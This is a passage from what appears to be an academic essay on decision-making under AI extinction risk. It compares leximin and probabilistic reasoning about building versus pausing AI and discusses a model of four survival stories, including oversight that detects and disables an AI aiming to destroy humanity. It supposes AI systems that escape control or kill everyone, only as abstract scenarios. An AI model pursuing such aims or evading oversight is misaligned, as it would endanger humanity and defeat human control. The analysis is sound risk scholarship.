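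A supporter of this argument can therefore let opponents list as many kinds of rival as they like. Counting a company, a government and a covert laboratory separately would only divide E into smaller states, and building is fatal in each of those too.

The argument works only if rival-caused extinction and own-AI extinction are equally bad. As before, leximin would rank Build higher if rival-caused extinction were even slightly worse.

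It also fails if a pause could lead to extinction in any other way. Suppose we add a state in which another catastrophe would kill everyone during the delay, but the chooser's AI would have prevented it. Pause is then fatal in a state where Build is not, and dividing that state into enough separate states ranks Build above Pause.

The jump in progress after a pause raises a similar problem, because an AI that would have been controllable after steady development might be lethal if it arrived suddenly. So it must be true both that lethal AI is lethal whoever builds it and that delay never turns an AI that would have been safe into one that kills everyone.

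In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives a reason to think delay can be harmful. He suggests that nuclear accidents cut off research that could have produced safer reactors, so the world still relies on older designs. Likewise, an AI accident might lead people to cut funding for AI research without stopping AI altogether. A powerful system could then emerge mainly by improving itself, when methods for overseeing it were out of date.

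MIRI expects that a long moratorium would give researchers time to understand AI well enough to make it safe. Bostrom thinks safety research would advance fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so he prefers a short pause just before deployment. They disagree partly about how much researchers can learn about controlling advanced AI before it exists. If researchers can learn most of it from weaker systems, delay is less likely to create new dangers.

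### Four survival stories as a partition

Cappelen and colleagues divide the future in a way that avoids long lists of disasters. They describe four "survival stories", each a way for humanity to survive AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
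- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom occurs only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. If each coin is fair, the chance of four tails is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/16. But the model has five possible endings, and someone who gave them equal weight would put the chance of doom at 1/5:

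| Ending | Four even chances | Equal weight on five endings |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Cultural plateau | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Alignment | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| Oversight | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Doom | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Both columns use the same endings, and neither uses evidence about AI. With even chances, each story is as likely to succeed as to fail once the earlier ones have failed, whereas with equal weights, all endings are equally likely. Either could seem a natural way to express ignorance.

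Cappelen and colleagues use the model to combine people's estimates and don't claim to be ignorant. Someone who gives each story a 10 per cent chance of success, if the earlier ones fail, should put the chance of doom at about 66 per cent, while someone who gives each a 90 per cent chance should put it at 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues find the 90 per cent estimates unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent.

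To turn these endings into states for the choice between Build and Pause, we have to replace the ban with a fact that doesn't depend on the choice, namely whether a ban would hold if the chooser tried for one. The stories then give four yes-or-no facts and sixteen combinations. If Build means making no attempt at a ban, it leads to doom in the two combinations where the other three stories all fail. Pause leads to doom in only one of these, where a ban would also fail. If all sixteen combinations are equally likely, the risk of doom is 1/8 for Build and 1/16 for Pause.

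Pause is fatal only where Build is fatal too, so leximin ranks Pause higher however we split the combinations. This follows from the model's assumption that trying for a ban has no effect on alignment or oversight. In Grossi's story about a failed ban, trying does have an effect. If the attempt could leave oversight out of date, there is another possibility, in which Pause is fatal but Build would have been survivable, and splitting can reverse the ranking again.

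Grossi also shows how refining the stories changes the estimate of 1/16. Some methods of oversight would use AI to monitor other AI, and he assumes that these work only if alignment has succeeded. Suppose oversight has a 50 per cent chance of success overall, divided equally between methods that depend on alignment and methods that don't. If alignment fails, only the methods that don't depend on it can work, so oversight has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance of doom rises from 6.25 per cent to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4, or 9.375 per cent. If a third kind of oversight depends on a successful ban, the same reasoning gives about 10.4 per cent.

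Adding survival stories, by contrast, lowers the probability of doom. If a fifth story, "something else saves us", has an even chance of being true, the probability falls to 3.125 per cent. If that story contains four separate possibilities, each with an even chance, the probability falls to about 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that we cannot put a sensible number or range on doom without knowing what has been left off the list.

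Grossi's argument about oversight is less convincing, because Cappelen and colleagues define oversight's chance of success as its chance once alignment has failed. Someone who chose 50 per cent on that basis should already have excluded methods that depend on alignment. Grossi's correction applies only to people who estimated oversight's chance of success in general and forgot to adjust for the failure of alignment. The problem of missing stories is harder to answer.

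In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their four stories are a useful way to divide up possible futures but not the only correct one. They accept a fifth, in which several advanced AIs exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. They also agree that missing stories make their estimate an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but we know enough about why people miss parties to expect it to cover most cases.

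That is a reasonable defence if we know as much about surviving AI as we do about parties, which seems doubtful. It also relies on judging how likely the missing possibilities are, so a leximin user who has no probabilities can't use it to decide whether an omitted state is safe to ignore.

### One deployment or a whole policy

So far the chooser has made a single decision, but people develop and deploy AI through many smaller ones. The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that we should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh uses an argument from Thoma's paper *Time for Caution* to show that the principle's verdict can depend on whether we apply it to one deployment or to all of them together.

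Suppose each of a hundred deployments has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the principle forbids any risk above 1 per cent. Each deployment is permitted on its own, but the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, so the policy of allowing all hundred is forbidden. Vredenburgh says the principle doesn't specify whether to assess each deployment or the whole policy. She doubts that politicians will assess the deployments together, given how they have handled climate change.

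Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but think an ideal decision-maker could avoid it. Society comes to depend on AI, so each year of development makes further development more likely, and the decision-maker should count that effect as part of the present choice. They add that the accumulated risk must pass the threshold at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when.

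Leximin has no threshold, but its ranking can also depend on the scope of the choice. Suppose each of the hundred deployments is fatal in a different state. In two further states, a rival would cause extinction if the chooser held back even one deployment. Everyone survives in all other states, and the two kinds of extinction are equally bad.

Going ahead with all hundred deployments is fatal in 100 states. Holding back one removes a fatal state but adds the two in which a rival would cause extinction, so it is fatal in 101. A chooser who considers one deployment at a time, assuming that the others will go ahead, will therefore approve every one. But holding back three is fatal in only 99 states, which is better than going ahead with all hundred, and holding back all hundred is fatal in only two.
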